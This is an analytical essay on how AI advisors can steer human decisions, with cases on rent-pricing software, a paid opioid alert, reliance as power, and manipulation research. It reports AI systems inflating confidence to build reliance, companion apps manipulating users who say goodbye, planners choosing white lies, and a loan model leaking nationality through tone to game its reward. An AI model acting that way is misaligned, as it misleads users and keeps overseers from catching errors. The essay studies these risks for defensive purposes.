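Renters brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements concern alleged collusion over rents, so their size is weak evidence of how much the acceptance features mattered.

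Attempts to ban such advice outright in the United States may also face free-speech challenges. New York passed a law against using the software to set residential rents, and a federal judge has temporarily blocked it. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts protected speech.

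### Practice Fusion: a paid alert

The evidence against Practice Fusion is stronger, because the company admitted taking a drug company's money for its opioid alert. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the money came from the drug company's marketing department, which also helped design the alert.

Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies, one for breaking the law against kickbacks and one for conspiring to break it. It signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid prosecution if it meets certain conditions. Of the $145 million it agreed to pay, about $26 million was for the criminal case. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations about thirteen more sponsored alerts and allegations that it made false statements to get its software certified. Practice Fusion did not admit the civil claims, and no court has ruled on them.

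The admission is stronger evidence of the opioid alert's purpose than of its effect. The government says that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but they would have written some of those anyway. Estimating the effect would require comparing these doctors with similar doctors who saw no alert.

Under the agreement, an independent organization must approve any sponsored alert before doctors see it. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct. Advance approval suits an alert with fixed wording and criteria, because a reviewer can read exactly what doctors will read. Approving answers in advance would be much harder with a language model that writes a new one for every patient.

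### Influence by design and by training

At Practice Fusion, people decided how to influence doctors and took money for it. The RealPage complaint also describes human choices, in how the software was designed and how staff were trained. Cursor's developers chose only the reward, and training produced broken calls and needless questions that they didn't want from Composer. The GPT-4o case is in between, because OpenAI chose to reward users' approval and then relied on that approval when it overruled its testers, but didn't intend to make the model flatter users.

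People who plan to influence a decision-maker tend to leave evidence such as invoices, messages and training manuals. Much of the case against Practice Fusion rested on who paid for the alert and why. An optimizer may find an equally effective method without anyone writing it down, so an investigator would need to see the reward and the records of how successive versions behaved. Ideally, they would also compare versions trained with and without a reward for acceptance.

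The remedies differ too. RealPage can delete a form that makes refusal laborious, and an auditor can check that it is gone. If training has made a model's phrasing harder to refuse, the developers would have to change the reward or the training data and then test whether people still accepted bad advice as often. Training again on the same reward could bring the problem back.

Training can accidentally teach an advisor tricks for influencing customers. A company that discovers such a trick and keeps it because the acceptance rate has gone up is responsible for it in much the same way as if it had designed the trick. Cursor had an obvious reason to remove Composer's tricks, because they left customers without working code. A company would have less reason to look for a trick that customers liked.

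## Whether seeking reliance is a form of seeking power

A trick that persuades someone to accept one recommendation may also make them more willing to accept the next, so the advisor can benefit from it more than once. Reliance is therefore useful for many purposes, as money is, since an advisor that people rely on can influence almost any decision they bring to it.

The argument that reliance is a kind of power runs as follows. An advisor whose goals extend over many decisions achieves more of them when people follow its advice. Reliance carries over from one decision to the next, as it did for the imagined doctor who kept trusting a hospital's AI after an update had changed its errors. Whatever the advisor's goals are, it therefore gains by building reliance early and using it later. (A goal here need only be a reward that the advisor's behaviour maximizes.)

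### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure how much of it an agent has in a situation *s* by averaging over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a randomly chosen reward function, and V* is the highest total reward the agent could earn under R starting from *s*. The discount factor γ is the weight of next period's reward relative to this period's. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current situation, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per period.

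Suppose an advisor repeatedly helps a doctor choose between two treatments, and its goal could be anything. Let each treatment's value to the advisor be a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to what the doctor would choose alone. If she ignores the advice, the advisor gets 1/2 on average. If she always follows it, the advisor gets the treatment it values more, which is worth 2/3 on average. If she accepts with probability *a*, the advisor's power, measured by this average, is 1/2 + *a*/6. With ten treatments, the best one averages 10/11, so the same rise in acceptance adds about two and a half times as much power.

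Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping more options open. In their proof, swapping the rewards of matching outcomes turns any reward function that favours the situation with fewer options into one that favours the situation with more. Reward functions that favour fewer options therefore cannot outnumber those that favour more.

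The theorem covers optimal behaviour in finite environments, and it requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one. An advisor that the doctor always follows meets this condition when compared with one she always ignores. A rise in acceptance from 60% to 80% fits the condition less well, because chance still decides some of the outcomes. "Most" also refers to a count of possible reward functions, but developers don't pick theirs at random. For example, a tutoring system rewarded when students solved problems without help would earn less reward if it made them dependent.

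The decider can take back reliance, unlike money. The doctor can stop following the advisor at any time, so its power lasts only while she trusts it or can't manage without it. This makes dependence more worrying than ordinary trust. Turner and colleagues also leave open when power-seeking agents take power away from others. An advisor can have power over the doctor's choice even if she doesn't accept its advice. If she always did the opposite of what it recommended, as some simulated people did in the reverse psychology experiments, it could still determine which treatment she chose.

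### Whether the reward favours controlling reliance

Reliance may be useful for most goals even if a particular advisor's reward gives it no reason to seek it. By the definition in *Agent Incentives*, an advisor has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if being able to choose its effect on that variable, separately from all its other effects, would change its reward.

For a medical advisor, this means holding today's recommendation and treatment fixed and changing only how much the doctor relies on the advisor next month. If the reward counts only today's decision, this change doesn't affect it, so the advisor has no control incentive over the doctor's reliance. It does have one if the reward also counts next month's acceptances. The doctor's medical training also affects whether she accepts recommendations, but the advisor can't change her training, so it has no control incentive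 over it.

Ward and colleagues prove that a system maximizing its reward can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from the system's decision, through that outcome, to the reward. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, because that depends on the numerical values.

### What lasting acceptance is worth

Suppose an advisor earns 1 each time the decider follows its advice, with a discount factor of 0.9 per period. The decider currently accepts 60% of the advice. If the advisor overstates its confidence today, acceptance rises to 80% in every later period. The value of that rise is

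0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.2 × 9 = 1.8

The advisor can gain at most 1 in any single period, so it would gain overall even if overstating its confidence made the decider certain to reject today's advice. An advisor that valued only the present decision would gain nothing from the later acceptance. Between these extremes, the value of later acceptance depends on how many later periods the advisor takes into account.

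| Later periods that count | Value of the rise in acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.03 |
| All | 1.80 |

With four later periods, the gain already exceeds the 0.6 that the advisor can expect from today's decision.

This assumes that the decider never discovers the overstatement. If discovery permanently cut acceptance to 40%, overstating confidence would benefit the advisor only if it went unnoticed for at least seven periods. A long horizon can therefore also discourage deception if people eventually learn the truth.

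### Short training episodes

In practice, most training rewards cover a single answer or a short conversation, so a model can't earn more reward by being relied on next month. Turner and colleagues' argument is also weak here, because an agent with a γ of 0 takes the largest immediate reward and gains nothing from having more options later. Long horizons may also be hard to train for, as Williams and colleagues found with conversations of up to ten turns.

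But developers also choose between finished versions of a model, and that choice can take into account results over a longer period than the training does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learning system behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that a change in the training method can reveal it. A company might train each version on single conversations, then keep the version whose users return most often over a month, which would reward future reliance even though the training did not.

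### Good advice also brings people back

People return to a good advisor, as they do to a good doctor, because the advice helps them. If the advisor is right more often than they are, relying on it more will usually improve their decisions. An advisor could also earn the 1.8 in the example honestly, by admitting uncertainty today, which would make it more believable tomorrow.

Even a permanent loss of skill need not be harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper doesn't count this as disempowerment, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values.

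### Dependence that no system seeks

A product can also make people dependent on it when the AI's own reward doesn't favour dependence. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) traces the conflict of interest to developers whose revenue depends on users' attention and retention. These developers have a reason to train and configure an assistant so that people keep using it, and each of its answers can still look helpful on its own.

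*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes attachment as a predictable result of systems optimized for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement. It argues that companies should answer for such foreseeable effects even if they did not intend them. If this explanation is right, the attachment does not come from an advisor seeking power, because either the company planned to keep users or nobody did.

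### How to tell the explanations apart

A rise in reliance fits all of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether the advice changes when only its effect on future reliance changes.

Researchers could give an advisor the same questions from the same users, with the same immediate reward, under two conditions. In the first, today's advice affects how readily users accept later advice, and that acceptance also earns reward. In the second, the researchers fix the later acceptance rates in advance. An advisor that sought reliance might express more confidence only in the first condition, where doing so could raise later acceptance, while one that was merely useful would give the same advice in both.

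Testing a finished model this way could miss habits it learned in training, since a model might overstate its confidence in both conditions because training had rewarded it for doing so. The researchers could therefore also train two copies, rewarding one when its own users accepted later advice and the other when a different advisor's users did. Both rewards would cover the same period, but only the first copy could increase its reward by making its users more reliant.

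Inspecting answers for suspicious content is easier than running this test, but can't replace it. In the *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) benchmark, an AI judge looks for uncalled-for ways of prolonging a conversation or encouraging another visit, such as ending on a cliffhanger or making the user feel guilty for being away. A judge can establish that an assistant does these things, but not why it does them.

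### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or did the research with its staff, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user let Claude make their moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem was potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300).

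The researchers also rated signs of dependence, from habitual checking to being unable to get through the day without the AI. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first. They analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs, and in about a quarter of them the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

Training directly on users' ratings could make this worse. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. However, the researchers also tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed.

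The problems became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the cause was new models, a change in who gave ratings, or users' growing willingness to confide in an AI.

The study's main limitation for the argument about power is that the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether advice in one conversation made a user more reliant in the next. In most of the worrying conversations, users asked for the verdicts and ready-made messages that Claude gave them.

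Studies that follow people for weeks offer better evidence on whether reliance carries over. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking versions increased people's distress at separation and their demand for future companionship, though people felt less understood. A month of daily emotional conversations did not improve their emotional health. People can therefore want to return to an AI that isn't helping them. However, attachment peaked at a moderate setting, and people resisted the most intense versions.

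Other findings are mixed. *Engagement-Optimized Care* cites experimental evidence that prolonged exposure to a sycophantic AI shifts people's requests for advice away from close friends and family. This matters for an advisor's power because people with fewer other advisors have less to check its answers against. But *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a study in which five weeks of social and emotional use increased attachment without increasing dependence. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which earlier mental health problems predicted dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Some adolescents may have been using AI to cope with problems they already had.

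### Apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer company more than advice, but many earn more when people stay longer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o write a user's side of short chats with six apps and end each one with a goodbye. They collected 200 replies per app. Flourish, a wellness app, never replied with emotional manipulation. The other five did so after an average of 37.4% of goodbyes, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

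The researchers then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and could then leave or stay. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
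| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept talking, while enjoyment did not. This counts against the idea that they stayed because the product was good.

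It is much weaker evidence that the apps were seeking lasting reliance. Pretending to grab someone's arm kept people about 47 seconds longer but raised their intention to quit by 28 points. A system that maximized use over many months would probably avoid that tactic and keep the hint about one more thing, which held people longest with no apparent drawback. Stated intentions about an imaginary app may not match what people do, but the pattern looks more like the pursuit of a short-term reward, or imitation of possessive characters in fiction, than a plan to gain influence. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from optimization, developers' prompts or fine-tuning.

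Users face the same uncertainty. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews in which people described companions that kept asking for reassurance, and some that claimed only they truly understood the user. One participant thought a companion's unprompted messages might partly be the platform nudging people to chat, but also said the companion had come to seem afraid of being ignored.

These studies show that products can foster dependence, but they don't establish that any system seeks it, because none of them varied how much an AI's words affect future reliance while holding everything else constant.

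### Taking reliance out of the reward

Developers could remove the incentive without first determining whether a system has acted on it. For a content recommender, *Agent Incentives* suggests replacing the reward for actual clicks with one for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the reward. Developers could similarly reward an advisor using a frozen model that predicts whether people will accept its advice. The advisor would have no incentive to make people more reliant, but it would still have an incentive to choose whatever wording the model predicted they would accept.

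Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalize this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world delicate if designers can't easily specify how it should be and a system could easily manipulate it. During training, they calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default behaviour. In the discounting example, the calculation would keep later acceptance at 60% whatever the advisor said today, so the gain of 1.8 would disappear. If acceptance rose for some other reason, the advisor could still respond to the change.

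They tested this on simulated recommenders that could gain by making users' tastes more predictable. The method slowed the drift in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An advisor trained this way could also create dependence as a side effect.

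The researchers didn't treat users' loyalty as delicate, because they considered it fine for a recommender to build loyalty through good service. An advisor's developers would have to decide whether reliance is more like taste or loyalty. If they protect reliance from the advisor's influence, they also remove the advisor's incentive to earn trust honestly.

The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened under the default behaviour. Beyond a single step, developers can't learn this from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. Simulating how a doctor's trust develops over a year is harder than simulating a recommender with ten types of user.

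### Shortening the horizon

A simpler option is to reward each step separately. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to maximize the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the step's actual consequences. The paper proves that the system then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

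One of the MONA experiments resembles an advisor steering a decider. A language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. After ordinary training across both steps, the model's rewrites still revealed nationality through their tone, such as by describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

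The protection failed when approval depended on outcomes. In this version, a frozen model made the loan decision from the summary, and the result determined the reward for writing the summary. The writer again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though the decider wasn't learning this time. An overseer who approved of advice because users later came back would create a similar problem.

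MONA therefore conflicts with the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues used to discourage misleading sales advice, because those ratings also reward a system for influencing what happens between the advice and the rating. The MONA researchers prefer to use foresight and to catch bad individual answers with other methods, since MONA doesn't prevent flattery within a single answer.

MONA can also keep a system from learning good plans that its overseers don't understand. The researchers point to a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have little chance of learning such a move. In early 2025, the researchers thought the risks from existing systems were too limited to justify giving up such plans, and recommended better monitoring first. For an advisor,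 MONA would also remove the long-term reward for admitting uncertainty, unless the overseer deliberately approved of such honesty.

Changing the advisor's reward leaves the developer's incentive in place. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* therefore proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement and retention from those that design training and evaluations. This would make it harder for a company that has removed future reliance from the model's reward to bring it back when choosing which version to release.

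## Where helpful influence becomes manipulation

Almost any useful advisor influences people. A tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only if it changes what students believe. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use this example to argue against treating all intentional influence as manipulation. They describe four elements that a definition could use instead (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), each of which is hard to measure.

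### Four elements of manipulation

The causal diagrams used to define incentives can show whether influencing people would raise a system's reward, but drawing them is hard because it is often unclear how to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences. Manipulation may also have nothing to do with reward, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.

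Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when its behaviour comes from something like planning how to achieve an objective. Researchers disagree about what counts as planning, and many tests require access to the system's goals and its model of the world. But a definition of manipulation without intent would cover accidents, such as a system misleading someone while trying random actions in training. Carroll and colleagues also cite the philosopher Baron, who argues that a human manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. That description could fit a company that rewards its model when people accept its advice and never checks how the model gets them to accept it.

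Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Influence they know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear how much they would need to know for the influence not to be covert. For example, a doctor may know that an AI wrote the advice but not that its developers rewarded the AI when people accepted its advice.

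Harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. For a single decision with a right answer, researchers can estimate this by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't. Changes in beliefs are harder to judge, because a news recommender changes its readers' beliefs even when it is just informing them. Somebody has to decide which changes are harmful, and people with different politics will disagree.

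### Three accounts from philosophy

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. This definition seems too broad in some cases. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking work on the emotions and may tell smokers nothing new, but they don't clearly seem manipulative. The definition can also be too narrow. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can manipulate the friend by mentioning some recent crashes, all of them real, and letting the friend reason from there.

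Another definition, from Susser and colleagues and quoted by Carroll and colleagues, is that manipulation is intentional, covert influence that exploits a person's "decision-making vulnerabilities". It is hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability. For example, trusting an advisor with a good record is usually sensible, but a bad advisor can exploit that trust.

A third test is whether the person would reject the influence if they learned about it. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand how they want to be influenced, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The second question is flawed because successful influence may also change the answer. For example, someone who trusts an advisor more because of inflated figures may be happy to trust it.

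### How a planner comes to tell a white lie

A robot that shares its teammate's goals can have a reason to lie to them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's picture of the situation. The robot's plan is the best one according to its own map, but looks strange on the person's map. The planner searches for the smallest set of changes, E, such that

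plan π is optimal in the person's map + E

The original method requires every change to agree with the robot's own map. According to the paper, without this requirement the planner could give explanations that contradict what the robot knows.

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a supervisor who asks a robot for a photo of a swimming pool and wonders why its planned route is so roundabout. The shortest honest explanation is that rubble blocks the way in two places. But the robot could justify the route with a single false statement, such as that the door between the engine room and the pool doesn't exist, or that rubble blocks it. A planner that looks for the shortest explanation and doesn't have to tell the truth will choose one of these lies.

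Lying requires a much larger search. Suppose each map contains 20 facts, and the maps differ on four. There are at most 2⁴, or 16, combinations of honest corrections. If the planner may lie by adding or removing any fact, the paper's formula gives up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, altered maps.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati then drop the requirement that the plan be the best one on the robot's own map, so the planner can look for a story that justifies any plan, including one that serves only the robot. They stress that somebody has to program these lies deliberately. That is true of their planner, but the language models that Wei and colleagues rewarded for persuasion invented evidence despite instructions to be honest.

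### Which lies people accept

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) reports a survey that asked 147 online workers to imagine two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. Of these, 49 judged a human misleading another human, 50 judged a robot misleading a human, and 48 judged a human misleading a robot. The researchers asked about each behaviour in the table, and asked again about the first three on the assumption that the teammate would probably find out.

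| Behaviour | Response | If the teammate would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely saying an area is clear, to steer the teammate elsewhere | Split in all three groups | Little change |
| Giving a false but simple explanation for a route | More favourable, with about 60% positive if the teammate was a robot | Support disappeared, unless the teammate was a robot |
| Blocking the teammate's path so that they have to unlock a door | Ambivalent between humans, more favourable if a robot did it, and about 60% positive if the teammate was a robot | Less support |
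| Giving a true explanation that played no part in the planning | More than half positive between humans, and higher if either teammate was a robot | Not asked |

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) cites the survey as evidence that ordinary users seem open to an agent that deceives people when this is guaranteed to help the team. That reading is generous, since the 60% figures are for misleading a robot. Across all the scenarios, people judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so. Support also fell when the teammate would find out, which suggests that many respondents expected the teammate to object.

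The groups were small, the situations were imaginary, and the questions assumed that the team would benefit. A later study described by QUT, an Australian university, also found that people accept some robot lies told for the greater good.

### Five practices compared

The next table applies the tests to well-meant versions of five practices. The example of withheld observations is an AI that deletes incompatible versions of CUDA from a list. The table leaves out incentive because in all five practices the system or its developers benefit from changing what the decider does. The last row and some of the other entries are guesses.

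| Test | Inflated confidence | Altered explanations | Withheld observations | Opposite recommendations | Suggestions shown only when likely to be accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system plan the influence? | No, its developers do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly its developers |
| Is it covert? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the user knows the rule | Yes | Partly |
| Does it make decisions worse? | Depends on the advisor's accuracy | No, if the target is right | No, if the AI knows enough | Not at first, but trust falls | Usually not |
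| Does it bypass reason? | No, it gives a false premise | Largely | No | Yes, if people reverse advice by reflex | No |
| Does it exploit a weakness? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Would people reject it if told? | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Almost certainly | Probably not |

Shortening the CUDA list is planned and often covert, but it exploits no weakness and most users would welcome it. Opposite recommendations can lower the immediate cost of a mission and still fail nearly every other test. Inflated confidence is the most difficult case for a definition based on harm. It improved people's answers when the advisor was much better than they were, but made the advice less useful when the advisor was only slightly better. Under that definition, the same display of confidence could count as manipulation in one product and not in another, while a definition based on covertness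 would treat both the same way.

Developers could also ask whether a practice would still work after they announced it. The CUDA list would work at least as well, because users would know why it was short. A person who learned that a robot was recommending the opposite of what it rated best would stop reversing its advice. But a practice can still be harmful even if it works when users know about it. The bookselling chatbot kept selling sponsored books after the researchers labelled them as sponsored.

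### Whether good results justify the influence

Accurate numbers can lead people to act on false beliefs, as when Xu and Dean's loan manager treats a true figure of 80% as if it were 67%. A developer who knows this and displays 80% anyway can expect the manager to be too cautious with good applicants. No presentation is neutral either, because the developer has to put something first on the screen and has to describe the same risk as either an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of failure. If every presentation influences the decision, it seems better to pick one that leads to good decisions than to leave it to chance.

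Still, some presentations are more honest than others. A figure tuned to one manager's psychology is deliberately miscalibrated, and it misleads anyone who reads it differently, such as a colleague who takes percentages at face value. The manager also can't tell whether a display was tuned to improve decisions or to increase the vendor's profit.

This argument has a long history in medicine. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), an earlier version of the survey paper, quotes ancient Hippocratic advice to conceal most things from patients, on the grounds that many got worse after learning about their condition. Support for such concealment has fallen among both doctors and patients. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a British court held a surgeon liable for failing to warn a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and she didn't have to prove that she would have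 refused the operation if warned. Part of the wrong was making the choice for her. The paper also describes the "cumulative harm" of placebos, which depend on patients' trust but reduce it as the practice becomes known.

The case against false figures and explanations seems stronger, because developers can often get much of the benefit openly. They could display 80% with a note that people tend to read such figures too cautiously. They could also describe where the AI does well and badly, which improved joint performance in an experiment. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* concludes that designers should either leave deception out or get people's consent in advance. But people who consented to a general policy of deception still couldn't tell which statements to doubt.

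### When the decider's job is to check the AI

A shopper mainly wants a good purchase, but a doctor or loan officer who oversees an AI also has to catch its mistakes. Influence that improves the average result can make these overseers worse at catching mistakes.

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. The developers then change the display so that the person checking the advice overrides it less often.

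| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right advice overridden | 150 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Correct final decisions | 81% | 89% |
| Correct final decisions if the AI's accuracy drops to 60% | 74% | 63% |

The change prevents 130 mistaken overrides but lets through 50 more of the AI's errors. If each of those errors does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a mistaken override, the change does more harm than good even if the AI stays 90% accurate. If both mistakes do equal harm, the change helps only while the AI is right more than about 78% of the time, and organizations employ a checker partly in case the AI gets worse.

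The change would also make a rise in overrides a weaker warning that something had gone wrong. If the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, overrides would rise from 210 to 340 per 1,000 cases without the change, but only from 30 to 53 with it. These numbers are invented, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, inflated confidence did make people adopt more wrong advice.

A white lie can keep a supervisor from correcting a robot's mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot lying for the team's benefit may have a faulty sensor. If the robot tells the supervisor where it detected rubble, she may know that a crew has already cleared it. If it instead tells her there is no door, she doesn't hear about the rubble, so she can't correct the mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to judge a robot that lied because of a mistake much more harshly than one that made an honest mistake.

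Good results may also make people less watchful. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, report that users become more cautious after encountering deceptive output from language models, but trust the technology more when they see advantages in using it. Higher average accuracy therefore doesn't show that an organization's checkers still catch errors. The organization could test them by including practice cases with advice it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

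### What the EU's AI Act covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments, gives the current wording.

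*Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only if a practice meets all these conditions. The distortion can be the practice's objective or its effect, so regulators don't always have to prove that anyone intended it. But the word "purposefully" makes it less clear whether the ban covers a trick that a model learned and its developers didn't intend.

Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. These categories are much narrower than the philosophers' idea of a weakness, and wouldn't cover an ordinary tendency to misread percentages. Both bans have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

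Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. These rules don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and sorting job applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards among the reasons for the changes.

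The manipulation ban probably doesn't cover the well-meant versions of the five practices, because they are unlikely to cause significant harm. It could cover altered explanations that push a judge to predict that black defendants will reoffend, since these could deprive people of their freedom. It could also cover inflated confidence in a ruinous investment, a list that hides a safer drug, or an opposite recommendation that leads to a serious injury. It almost certainly wouldn't cover a filter that hides unpromising code suggestions.

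In high-risk uses, Article 14 could also cover some well-meant practices, because it doesn't depend on proof of harm. A loan officer can hardly interpret an explanation correctly if the developers altered it to steer them, and they can't question an observation they never saw. Adjusting a confidence figure may help people interpret the output in an average case, as a developer might argue, if they misread the original figure, but an overseer also needs to know the system's actual confidence.
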